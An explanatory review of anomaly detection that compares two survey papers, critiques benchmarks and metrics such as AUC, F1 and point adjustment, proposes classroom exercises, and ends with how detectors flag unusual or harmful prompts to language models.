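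The comparison was also uneven. On MVTec-AD, the autoencoder and the adversarial network learned only from the product pictures, while the deep one-class method used pretrained features. Its lead may therefore come more from those features than from the one-class method. Ruff and colleagues gave SVDD a different advantage by using a small set of labelled examples to choose its kernel width.

### Right for the wrong reasons

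On one MNIST-C corruption, which inverts the pixels in two vertical stripes, eight of the nine methods reached an AUC of 100.0% and the other reached 99.9%. To see whether they found the stripes in the same way, Ruff and colleagues used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides an anomaly score among the pixels responsible for it. They rewrote each detector as an equivalent neural network and worked backwards through it. For kernel density estimation, this divides the score first among the training examples nearest to the picture, and then among the pixels that contribute most to the distance from them.

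For a striped digit 1, kernel density estimation highlighted the stripes but also parts of the digit. The deep one-class method responded strongly to vertical edges, and the autoencoder also highlighted spots in the corners of the picture. All three scored perfectly on this corruption but would probably differ on others. For example, a detector that responds to vertical edges might miss a horizontal stripe.

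A more serious case came from the wood pictures in MVTec-AD, where kernel density estimation had the best AUC of the nine methods, 94.7%, although it uses only raw pixels. In a picture of wood with a liquid stain, most of the method's anomaly score came from the vertical grain and little from the stain. Other wood pictures gave the same result. The defective pictures must therefore have happened to differ in grain as well. Ruff and colleagues call this *Clever Hans* behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's unintended reactions.

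Ruff and colleagues suggest three remedies: adding training or test pictures that break the link between grain and defects, changing the model, or combining several detectors. For the wood, they changed the kernel so that it in effect blurs each picture horizontally before comparing it with others, which weakens the grain but leaves the stains visible. The AUC fell to 87%, which would have put the method sixth instead of first. They consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate of how the method would do on new wood.

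The repair was only partial, raising the similarity between the highlighted pixels and those experts had marked from 0.34 to 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the explanation technique. The wood example also examines only one detector. SVDD, which scored 94.1%, may depend on the grain too, since it is another kernel method on raw pixels.

Highlighting pixels explains an anomaly best when the image contains something that shouldn't be there. Ruff and colleagues ask what an explanation should show for an all-black image among handwritten digits, where the anomaly is the missing digit.

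### ADBench

The largest comparison from this period, *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), covers data in rows and columns. The researchers ran 98,436 experiments with 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. Ten of the datasets came from pictures and texts, which they converted to lists of numbers with pretrained networks. They trained each algorithm with its default settings on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

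None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than all the others. Deep SVDD and another deep method did surprisingly badly compared with shallow ones. Han and colleagues suggest that deep methods are harder to train and tune without labels, so the default settings may have put them at a disadvantage.

With only 1% of the training anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods (in the 2021 review's sense) beat the best unsupervised one. The semi-supervised methods had a median AUC of 75.6%, against 60.8% for fully supervised methods. Labels also protected against masking. When Han and colleagues copied the anomalies until each appeared six times, the median AUC of unsupervised methods fell by 16%, while that of semi-supervised and supervised methods hardly changed.

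They also generated anomalies of four known types, starting from a model of each dataset's normal data:

| Type | How they made the anomalies | Best unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Local | widened the spread of each group of normal data | local outlier factor |
| Global | drew values evenly from a range slightly wider than the data | distance to the k-th neighbour |
| Dependency | removed the relations between features | distance to the k-th neighbour |
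| Clustered | moved the centres of the groups | one-class support vector machine |

For the first three types, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that had labels. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that knowing the type of anomaly can help more than having some labels. But the first two results follow partly from how they define the anomalies. They define local anomalies as deviations from the neighbourhood, which the local outlier factor measures. Their global anomalies are spread evenly, so the best test is a threshold on density, which the distance to the k-th neighbour estimates.

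The datasets raise a similar problem, because the points labeled as anomalies aren't always rare. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (2023) lists how common anomalies are in 47 datasets. The share ranges from 0.03% in smtp (30 of 95,156 records) to 39.9% in SpamBase, where the anomalies are junk e-mails. Junk mail that common needn't lie where the data are sparse, so an unsupervised method that does badly on SpamBase may be designed to find something other than junk mail.

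### Scores since 2025

The review by Ruff and colleagues asked for more difficult public datasets and called MVTec-AD an excellent example, but it soon stopped being difficult. The best average in their comparison was 87.9%, while *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* reports 99.9% with a single model for all 15 products. With only eight normal pictures of each product, the same method reached 98.7%. It scored 99.3% on VisA, but only 92.1% on Real-IAD, which shows 30 kinds of object from five angles.

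When the best methods are that close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer rank them. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) point out that leading methods often differ by less than one percentage point, while results vary by chance between training runs. Their dataset has more than 8,000 pictures of eight harder subjects, including transparent objects, overlapping objects and products whose normal appearance varies a lot. Some defects are extremely small, and the lighting can differ between training and test images. Its publisher, the software company MVTec, keeps the answers to part of the test secret and scores submissions on its own server, so researchers can't adjust their methods to those answers.

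Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a reconstruction method that first summarises the normal parts of each picture in a few "prototypes". Its AUC for whole pictures fell from 99.7% on MVTec-AD to 63.4% on the public test of MVTec AD 2. The default of six prototypes had worked well on the older benchmarks, but a single prototype did better on the new one, with an AUC of 65.7%. A setting chosen on one benchmark may therefore be wrong for the next.

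Their results also show how much the choice of measure matters. *AU-PRO* measures how well a detector locates defects. It is the share of each defect that the detector covers, averaged over all defects and then over all thresholds that keep the false alarm rate for pixels within a limit. On MVTec AD 2, the six-prototype model scored 54.9% with a limit of 30%, but 26.7% on the same pictures with a limit of 5%.

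The main measure in the yearly competition on this dataset is the *F1 score* for pixels, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, report these scores on the secret part of the test:

| Method | Lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
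| Best entry of 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

SuperADD is a nearest-neighbour method that uses features from DINOv3, a large pretrained network, and needs no training of its own. Its average score doesn't show how much its results vary between products. It scored 88.5% on fabric but 11.6% on cans, and 0.4% on cans under mixed lighting. Roming and colleagues say some defects on the cans in the public test are barely visible to the human eye.

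An F1 score also depends on the threshold, so part of the gap between methods may come from how it was set. Roming and colleagues set theirs from normal pictures alone. They held back one eighth of the training pictures, found the value that 95% of the scores in them fall below, and multiplied it by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5. They report that *SuperAD*, the 2025 method they built on, instead used the threshold that worked best for each product on test pictures with known answers, which a factory could not do for defects it has not yet seen.

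F1 scores are much higher for whole pictures than for pixels. *RoBiS* (2025) reports 79.6% for whole pictures and 51.0% for pixels on the same secret test. But F1 is easy to raise when anomalies are common. On the original MVTec-AD, a program that flagged every picture would have 73% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 84%.

### Beyond the standard pictures

Modifying an existing dataset can also change how methods rank. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec-AD with the same products and defects but random textures in the background. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and the order of the methods sometimes changed.

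Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, tested 19 detectors on shiny metal parts, in work with Los Alamos National Laboratory. They divided the pictures into three groups that differed in colour. One detector was best on two of the groups, another on the third, and yet another when they trained on all the pictures together. CFlow, a method based on normalizing flows, had an F1 score (averaged over normal and defective parts) of 0.86 on the first group and 0.17 on the second. The individual numbers are imprecise, because the second group's test set had only ten defective parts, so each missed defect lowered recall by ten points. Still, changing the resolution or removing the colour also affected the methods very differently.

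Szklarzewski and colleagues suspected that some of the errors came from the data. They ran every detector on its own training pictures, all supposedly normal, and picked out those that at least six detectors flagged. They used this list to decide which pictures specialists should check first, and did not relabel any automatically. Agreement among detectors doesn't prove a defect, since many of them may make the same mistake.

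Measurements over time bring another difficulty, because an anomaly can last for many time steps. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) cites findings that *point adjustment* inflates scores. This practice counts a whole anomalous period as detected if the detector flags any step in it. Suppose anomalous periods last 100 steps each and make up 10% of the data. A program with no skill, which flags 3% of all steps at random, has a 95% chance of flagging at least one step in a given period. After point adjustment, its recall is about 95%, its precision 78% and its F1 score 86%.

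Researchers have since proposed better measures, but trying many settings and reporting the best can still mislead. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) tested how often guesses without skill reach 90% of the best real detector's score. A single attempt did so at most 12% of the time on any measure and benchmark. The best of 41 attempts did so 35% of the time for one measure on the NAB benchmark. On the SMD benchmark, where the real detectors were strong, most measures showed little inflation even with 41 attempts.

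### A hundred anomalies in a million events

As with the bank's fraud detector, most alerts can be false when anomalies are rare, even if the detector does very well on a benchmark. With a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, precision depends heavily on the share of anomalies:

| Data | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD test set, 1,258 anomalies in 1,725 pictures | 1,132 | 5 | 99.6% |
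| A factory with 100 defects in 10,000 products | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 100 anomalies in 1,000,000 events | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The AUC is the same in all three cases if the score distributions for normal and for anomalous observations don't change from case to case, because recall and the false alarm rate don't depend on the sizes of the two groups. In the last case, at least half of the alerts are genuine only if the detector raises at most 90 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 0.009%. Rates up to that limit take up only 0.009% of the ROC curve's width, so the difference between perfect and useless detection in that range changes the AUC by at most 0.009 percentage points.

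Low precision can be acceptable when a miss does much more harm than a second check. Ruff and colleagues give an example with 3,772 patient records, of which 93 show a thyroid disorder. They trained a one-class support vector machine on six measurements per patient and at first reached an AUC of 83.9% on the records they used for tuning. The measurements had different ranges, so those with the widest ranges dominated the distances between records. Subtracting each measurement's median and dividing by its interquartile range raised the AUC to 98.6%. To avoid missing patients, they accepted a false alarm rate of about 15%.

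On the final test, the detector had an AUC of 99.2% and flagged all of the roughly 28 patients. It also flagged 14.8% of the healthy people, about 160, so only about one in seven of those it flagged was ill. This is reasonable for deciding who should have a more thorough test, but not who should have treatment.

For a team that can check only k alerts, the usual measure is *precision at k*, the share of true anomalies among the k highest scores. A detector with a much lower AUC can do better on this measure. Suppose that, in the data with 100 anomalies among a million events, detector A gives 1,000 normal events the highest scores, followed by all 100 anomalies. Detector B puts 60 anomalies at the top and ranks everything else at random. A has an AUC of 99.9% and B has 80%. But a team that can check 50 alerts finds no anomalies with A and 50 with B. If the team can check 1,100 alerts, A is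 better, because it finds all 100 anomalies and B finds about 60.

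## How well do the two texts teach the missing definition?

The best detector depends on which anomalies someone wants to find and how many alerts they can check, so students need to practice making these decisions as well as learn the methods. Chandola and colleagues start from applications and state an assumption for each family of techniques. Ruff and colleagues start from a formula and show which choices complete it.

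### Starting from applications

The 2009 survey's passage on sensor networks shows how starting with applications can teach students, without any mathematics, that "anomaly" has no general definition. Chandola and colleagues point out that an unusual reading may mean that a sensor is broken or that it has detected an event, such as an intrusion. A technician wants to find broken sensors and a guard wants to find intruders, but the reading may look the same to both.

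The reader then learns from the assumptions to ask when a technique fails. The distance to the k-th neighbour fails when clusters differ in density, so Chandola and colleagues next present the local outlier factor. That method takes each point's neighbours from a sphere around it, which suits a round cluster better than points along a line. They therefore add the *connectivity-based outlier factor*, which builds a neighbourhood one point at a time. It always adds the point closest to those already included, so the neighbourhood can follow the line.

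The survey is weaker on choosing between families of techniques. A table lists the statistical models, neural networks, spectral techniques and rule-based systems that researchers had tried for faults in machines, but Chandola and colleagues don't say which family's assumption suits a worn engine. They do say that most anomalies in this field are contextual or collective, so the journal version's lack of techniques for collective anomalies matters to an engineer.

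### Starting from a formula

A formula makes it easier to see what methods have in common. Under classification, the 2009 survey describes *replicator neural networks*, which are autoencoders by another name. PCA comes five sections later, under spectral techniques, so a beginner could easily miss the connection. Ruff and colleagues put both methods in the reconstruction group, where the reader can see that they differ mainly in the feature map.

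As the example of the student's watch showed, the bank has to choose between two laws of normal behavior. A student may miss this and mistake the formula for a definition that requires no choices, because Ruff and colleagues call P⁺ the "ground-truth law of normal behavior" in a given task, which sounds like a fact to be discovered.

Ruff and colleagues correct this impression later in the same section, where they write that the problem has "many degrees of freedom" and list 13 properties of the data that should guide the choice of method. These include whether the features have different scales, whether the context matters and whether the distribution changes over time. For a beginner, the list is at least as useful as the formula. However, only one entry, on whether low-level or semantic anomalies are relevant, directly concerns what the user wants to find.

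Summaries of the definition can easily omit the correction. *Anomaly Review* (Lee, 2025), a set of slides from Seoul National University, defines an anomaly by low density, as the 2021 review does. The next slide lists the normal and anomaly distributions as "unknown information". That is true once someone has decided whose behaviour counts as normal, but neither slide mentions that decision.

### Passages that mislead beginners

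Chandola and colleagues state that nearest-neighbour techniques assume dense neighbourhoods around normal observations. Four pages later they list as an advantage that these techniques make no assumptions about the data's distribution and are "purely data driven". They probably mean that the user doesn't have to choose a curve, such as a Gaussian. But dense neighbourhoods are a property of a distribution, and some normal data lack them. A sales representative who pays in a different town every day makes honest payments with no close neighbours, and the technique would flag them. The survey makes a similar claim for information-theoretic techniques, although these depend heavily on the chosen measure of complexity.

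On the next page, Chandola and colleagues mistakenly write that normal observations without close neighbours and anomalies with close neighbours both result in missed anomalies. Normal observations without close neighbours, such as the sales representative's payments, would instead be false alarms.

Some of the survey's scores are also reversed, as with the histogram whose tall bins get high anomaly scores. One technique counts how many frequent combinations of values an observation contains, and this count is highest for ordinary observations. A formula for contextual anomalies combines probabilities so that behaviour typical of its context gets the highest score. A student who programs either one as printed has to reverse the ranking to find the anomalies.

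The 2021 review has a confusing passage in its thyroid example. Ruff and colleagues set ν, which roughly controls the false alarm rate, to 15%. They explain that about 12% of the population is at risk of thyroid dysfunction and that they chose a slightly higher value to guard against contamination. But only about 2.5% of the training records came from ill patients, and the explanation would make sense if that figure were about 12%. A beginner might conclude that the false alarm rate should match how common the disease is. Their other argument, that a second test does much less harm than a missed disease, is better.

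### In the classroom

Lecturers still give different definitions. In *Anomaly Detection Part I*, slides for a master's module at the University of Hertfordshire, Graber defines an anomaly as a pattern that doesn't conform to expected behaviour, much as the 2009 survey does. In *Outlier and anomaly detection*, a lecture at the Czech Technical University, Pevný (2024) defines an outlier by how much it deviates from the other observations, while Lee uses density.

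Instructors use the 2009 survey in their teaching. Graber follows its classification of techniques and includes the survey in the reading materials. A 2017 lecture in CS 5323, a computer security course, also takes its classification from Chandola and colleagues, and their 2007 version is among the week 12 files for the course STA551.

The CS 5323 slides repeat some of the survey's problems. One slide gives the assumption about close neighbours, and the next says the techniques make no assumptions about the data distribution. For clustering, the slides combine two of the survey's three assumptions into one, so students don't see that a small cluster can be normal under one and anomalous under the other. But the slides give the original formula for the local outlier factor instead of the survey's simplified one.

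Graber and the CS 5323 slides also reproduce the survey's first figure. It shows two regions marked as normal, and two single points and a small group of points marked as anomalies. Because the figure is already marked, students don't have to answer the hardest question, which is whether the small group is a third kind of normal behaviour.

A 2023 tutorial at PAKDD, a data mining conference, lists the 2021 review by Ruff and colleagues as a key reference, along with Charu Aggarwal's textbook *Outlier Analysis* and a 2021 review by Guansong Pang and colleagues that concentrates on deep learning. The tutorial's outline treats shallow and deep models separately, although Ruff and colleagues wrote their review to connect them.

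Some courses build on neither review. The page for the University of Bucharest's 2026–27 course gives Aggarwal's book as the main reference and doesn't mention Chandola and colleagues or Ruff and colleagues. Students read research papers before class and implement the methods in the laboratory. Its family names also differ from those in both reviews:

| Method | Chandola and colleagues | Ruff and colleagues | Bucharest course |
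|---|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbour, local outlier factor | nearest neighbour | distance-based | density-based |
| One-class support vector machine | classification | one-class classification | distance-based |
| PCA | spectral | reconstruction | dimensionality reduction |
| Autoencoder | classification | reconstruction | dimensionality reduction |

Graber groups Isolation Forest with classification techniques, Ruff and colleagues group it with distance-based ones, and in Bucharest it counts as tree-based. A student who has learned only the family names may therefore think two courses teach different methods when they teach the same one. It is safer to remember the assumption behind a method.

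The word "semi-supervised" causes similar trouble. Graber and Lee both use it to mean training on normal examples only, as the 2009 survey does. Lee thus combines the 2021 review's definition of an anomaly with a usage that Ruff and colleagues reject as confusing.

None of this material measures what students learn, though Graber lists four intended outcomes, including the ability to identify which algorithm to use for a particular problem. A useful experiment would have two groups of students each read a different one of the two reviews, then show both groups an unfamiliar dataset. The researchers could ask what the students would need to know before calling anything in it anomalous, and count how many ask about the purpose.

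### Prerequisites and a reading order

Most of the 2009 survey requires only averages, standard deviations, distances and basic probability, though the Mahalanobis distance and the spectral techniques also need matrices. Readers of the 2021 review should know probability densities, integrals and matrix algebra, and understand how training reduces a loss. The Bucharest course, which covers many of the same methods, lists an undergraduate course in numerical methods as a prerequisite, and textbooks on matrix computations and the mathematics of machine learning as background.

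It makes sense to start with the 2009 survey, because a reader who has seen several assumptions fail will notice what the formula leaves open. One possible order is:

1. Read sections 1 and 2 of the 2009 survey, then the application in section 3 that is most familiar.
2. Read sections 5 to 7, on neighbours, clusters and statistics. After each assumption, try to guess the disadvantages before reading them.
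3. Work through the three imaginary datasets in section 11.
4. Read section II of the 2021 review, including the list of data properties, and write down every choice the definition requires.
5. Read the two worked examples in section VIII. In the thyroid example, Ruff and colleagues first leave out a necessary step and then explain how the poor result revealed it.
6. Read sections III to VI for the methods and the general formula, then section VII on evaluation.

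Readers who work with sequences should also read section 11 of the 2007 version, which covers collective anomalies. The imaginary datasets are in section 12 of the same version.

### Three exercises

Five thermometers in a cold store, A to E, each record the temperature once an hour for six hours. Thermometer C always shows 12°C. The others show 4°C, except in the fifth hour, when they also show 12°C. Students flag every reading that is more than three degrees from the median of a comparison group. They do this with three groups: the same thermometer's readings, all readings from the same hour, and all 30 readings.

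| Comparison group | Readings flagged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same thermometer | A, B, D and E in the fifth hour | someone left the door open |
| Same hour | C in the other five hours | C is broken |
| All 30 readings | all ten readings of 12°C | a mixture of the two |

The first two comparisons have no flagged reading in common, and both miss C's reading in the fifth hour. Students should find that they can't choose a comparison until they know whether they are looking for open doors or broken thermometers.

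Students train a one-class support vector machine, without labels, on 60% of the public thyroid patient records that Ruff and colleagues used. They set ν to 15% and try the same 11 kernel widths as the review, with and without rescaling the measurements. They compare the results on a validation set that includes nine labelled patients with a thyroid disorder. If they reproduce the review's results, rescaling will raise the best AUC by about 15 points, and without rescaling the best width will lie at one end of the range, which is a sign that something is wrong.

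The students then hide the labels and choose again. They can no longer calculate an AUC, and counting alarms on the training records helps little, because ν limits the share outside the boundary to about 15% at every width. They have to justify their choice by what the measurements mean and which differences matter to a doctor. They should also notice that, although the detector was trained without labels, they first chose its settings using nine labelled patients.

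In this game, one student, the designer, receives 100 normal sensor readings and writes a rule that flags at most five of them. An opponent who knows the rule then invents 20 faulty readings. The opponent can always win by repeating one accepted value 20 times. The designer will probably object that a working sensor never does this, and may add a rule against repeated values.

In the next round, the opponent can copy a stretch of the original readings that the new rule accepts, as if the sensor were replaying an old recording. A fixed rule that accepts the originals also accepts an exact copy. The designer then needs something that the 100 normal readings don't contain, either an assumption about which faults the sensor can have (and so about the anomaly distribution P⁻) or another measurement, such as one from a second sensor.

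## What does it imply for flagging unusual inputs to AI systems?

For an image classifier, the classes its builders chose define what is normal. If they trained it on cats and dogs, a photograph of an aeroplane is out of distribution. The classifier will still label the aeroplane a cat or a dog, so its users want a warning about such pictures.

The simplest warning uses the classifier's own confidence. Its last layer gives each class k a number s_k, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities:

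p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The detector flags a picture if its largest probability is low. Suppose a picture scores 4 for cat and 1 for dog, which gives it a 95% probability of being a cat. A picture that scores −1 and −4 also gets 95%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A picture that hardly resembles either animal can therefore get the same probability as an obvious cat. For this reason, some detectors use the largest s_k instead, which here drops from 4 to −1.

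Other detectors take the features from the second-to-last layer and compute their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using the within-class covariance matrix.

Li and colleagues showed with their stripes and dogs that both kinds of score can accept foreign pictures. They also tried adding an extra class for "something else". They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Outlier Exposure lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on pictures whose appearance had changed but whose classes had not. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that classifies the new images correctly to one that flags them all.

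### What is a normal prompt?

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The general models behind today's chatbots learned from a large part of what people have written, and people use them for almost anything. These models have no list of classes, so flagging unusual *prompts*, the texts that users send, requires another candidate for P⁺.

One candidate for what counts as normal is the text the model was trained on. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) apply the 2021 review's density definition to text, but they call the distribution of normal data for a large language model ambiguous, because training has several phases with different data. The training data are also often secret, and so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training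 a small model only on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that a typo was outside its training data.

A company could instead use the normal traffic of its own service, which is easier to record but changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found significant shifts in prompts across time, user groups and places.

A third possibility is to call an input normal if the model handles it reliably. This definition can give different results from both of the others. Typos are common on the web and in chat, but they make models less accurate. When Suresh and colleagues put one typo into 5% of the words in exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a newer model that reasons before answering, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) focus on reliability in *From Out-of-Distribution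 Detection to Hallucination Detection*, where they use out-of-distribution scores to find wrong answers in reasoning tasks.

Finally, "normal" can mean permitted. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose modelling acceptable prompts and treating any significant deviation as a possible threat.

Suppose a user asks a bank's chatbot, in Welsh and with several typos, how to block a lost card. Another user asks it in plain English to write a convincing message "from the bank" requesting customers' PINs.

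| What counts as normal | Lost card, in Welsh | Fake bank message, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | unusual, since little of it is Welsh | normal, since it contains many such messages |
| The bank's usual traffic | unusual, except perhaps in Wales | unusual request in familiar words |
| Inputs the model handles reliably | doubtful until someone tests it | normal |
| Permitted requests | normal | anomalous |

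The right response differs too. If the model can't handle a question, the bank might pass it to an employee. The bank should refuse the fake message. If traffic merely looks different from last month's, the bank may only need to find out why.

### Perplexity

The oldest of the main methods asks how well a language model can predict the text. The model first splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The *perplexity* of a text with T tokens is

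exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ).

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if each token were one of 2.8 equally likely options. Dividing the total log-probability by T, the number of tokens, keeps long texts from looking anomalous just because they are long.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared perplexity with a classifier's softmax confidence. When film reviews were normal and reviews of businesses were anomalous, perplexity had an AUC of 98.7% and confidence had 57.5%. When the five most common topics in a news collection were normal and the other 36 were anomalous, confidence did better, with 78.9% against 60.2%. Perplexity depends on every token, so it is highly sensitive to style and vocabulary and can miss a semantic anomaly in familiar prose.

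The film reviews also show why the choice of P⁺ matters. The classifier, which judged whether a review was positive, was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% on the business reviews. A detector that flagged all the business reviews would spot the new source almost perfectly, but it would not help predict the classifier's errors.

Newer results are also mixed. Hofmann and colleagues used a model trained to summarise BBC articles and computed the perplexity of its summaries. When used to detect articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUC of 41.7%, so those articles tended to look more normal than the BBC's. Perplexity did relatively better in translation, beating most other methods applied to the model's output. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has few good translations but an article has many good summaries, so a summary can be hard to predict without anything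 being wrong.

Rare languages are a likely source of false alarms. Programs that detect machine-written text often use token probabilities too, and *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that two such programs did badly in Chinese, Arabic and Greek, and in languages with many accent marks, such as Czech. The tokenizer splits text in these languages into smaller fragments, which makes the probabilities less stable. A perplexity filter for prompts would have the same problem.

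*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to compare a text's likelihood under a general model with its likelihood under a copy fine-tuned on normal examples. A rare language lowers both likelihoods, so much of its effect should cancel. This is the ratio p⁻/p⁺ again, with the general model used in place of the anomaly distribution. Ganguly and colleagues object that the method needs two models and assumes that the general model covers every anomaly.

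### Distances between activations

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so a detector can use them as features.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built such a detector from harmless examples alone. Its simpler version works as follows:

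1. Run about 206,000 harmless examples through the model and record the activations at the last token of each response.
2. Convert them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. In a typical case, 4,096 numbers become 16,384, of which about 100 are active.
3. Sort the examples into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means.
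4. Keep only the features that are active most often.
5. Score a new example by the sum of its absolute differences from the nearest cluster centre in those features.

Because the score uses the end of the response, the model has to write an answer before the detector can judge it. Chen and colleagues tested the detector on requests for harmful content, hateful text and adversarial attacks. They also tried two collections of harmless text from sources missing from the reference set, one of everyday situations to complete and one of requests for help. The table gives the results with a threshold that flags 5% of familiar harmless text, except for the AUC, which needs no threshold:

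| Model | AUC | Recall | False alarms on new harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 76% | 29% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B | 91% | 68% | 73% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 94% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 43% | 83% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 90% | 54% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86% | 26% | 62% |

The last column matters most for anyone who wants to use the detector, because it shows that the detector flagged most of the new harmless text on four of the six models. The AUC doesn't show this because it compares harmful text only with familiar harmless text.

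Chen and colleagues then labelled 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540 texts), and used these labels to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. False alarms on the new harmless text fell to at most 4.1%. But the remaining test texts came from the same two collections as the labelled ones, so this correction works for a new kind of harmless text only once someone has noticed it. The next new kind may cause false alarms again.

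They attribute the method's success to similar texts sharing a small set of active features. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. On the five larger models, an ordinary Mahalanobis distance without clusters had an average AUC of 89.3%, compared with 90.4% for the new method. Choosing the features separately for each cluster, which should help if the structure is local, lowered the new method's average to 79.0%.

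Suresh and colleagues also use a sparse autoencoder, but they score the prompt before the model starts to answer:

‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, s is the median error on training data, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples in which that feature is active. A feature active in half the examples adds nothing, while one active in 1% of them adds 4.6 times its strength. In the small model trained on clean stories, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features.

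Giving a whole text a single score also requires combining its tokens, and averaging them can hide an anomaly. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with two tokens of two features each. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while foreign texts have theirs near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average about (0, 0). Hofmann and colleagues' method learns which tokens to give more weight, and on the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail it reached an AUC of 97.5%, compared with 69.0% for the averaged Mahalanobis distance.

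### Unusual or just written differently?

Ganguly and colleagues use separate embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Their detector, T3, describes each prompt by its nearest-neighbour relations to a reference set of harmless instructions, in three such models, and then applies a one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussians. They compared it with content classifiers such as DuoGuard, which learned from labelled examples of harmful text. The table shows the AUC on four of their tests, using the support vector machine for T3:

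| Harmful examples | T3 | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 99.4% | 82.7% |
| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| XSTest, prompts that test where the line lies | 58.0% | 84.2% |

The harmless examples in these tests were instructions to an assistant, like T3's own data. Offensive social media posts differ from instructions in style as well as content, so part of T3's success on them may come from the style. Harmful questions in BeaverTails look much like harmless ones, and T3 did little better than guessing there.

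The same design makes the results on code and foreign languages hard to interpret. T3 had an AUC above 99% on harmful prompts about code, and between 97.7% and 98.2% on toxic text in each of 14 languages, although its reference set was in English. But the harmless examples again came from its own collection, so a detector that flagged every Japanese sentence would do very well on the Japanese test. T3 did equally well in English, so it must use more than the language, but these tests don't measure how often it would flag harmless Japanese questions or harmless code.

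### Asking a language model

One can also describe what is normal and ask a language model whether a text fits. In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) gave models a text and the names of the normal categories, and asked for an anomaly score with a reason. On one news collection, GPT-4o's AUC rose from 76.7% to 99.0% when the prompt also named the anomalous category. On text messages, naming spam as the anomaly raised it from 79.4% to 98.6%. These models are old by now, but the reason for the improvement is not specific to them. A prompt that names the anomaly shows which differences matter, so the model doesn't have to infer them.

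The method suits assistants with a fixed list of tasks, such as booking a flight or checking a balance, where any request that fits none of them is out of scope. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared Claude with RoBERTa, a smaller model trained for the task, on a standard test of this kind. Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa 58.1%. Their F1 scores of 85.0% and 73.0% imply that about 84% of Claude's alarms were correct, against 98% of RoBERTa's, so Claude also raised more false alarms. Claude had a clearer advantage when the list changed. Given the task list for each of two applications, it handled both with about 94% accuracy, while RoBERTa scored 0% on the second because it could not output labels it had never learned.

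Running a large model on every request is slow and expensive, so Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, use a small classifier first and send only the requests it is uncertain about to a language model. But if the classifier confidently mislabels an out-of-scope request, the language model never checks it.

### Describing what is unwanted

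The builders of a content classifier don't have to define what is normal. They describe what they want to block and train the classifier to recognise it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses one document per category, and the document on harassment has more than 300 lines. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also describes what the classifier should let through, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims, because a topic such as self-harm includes both dangerous and legitimate requests.

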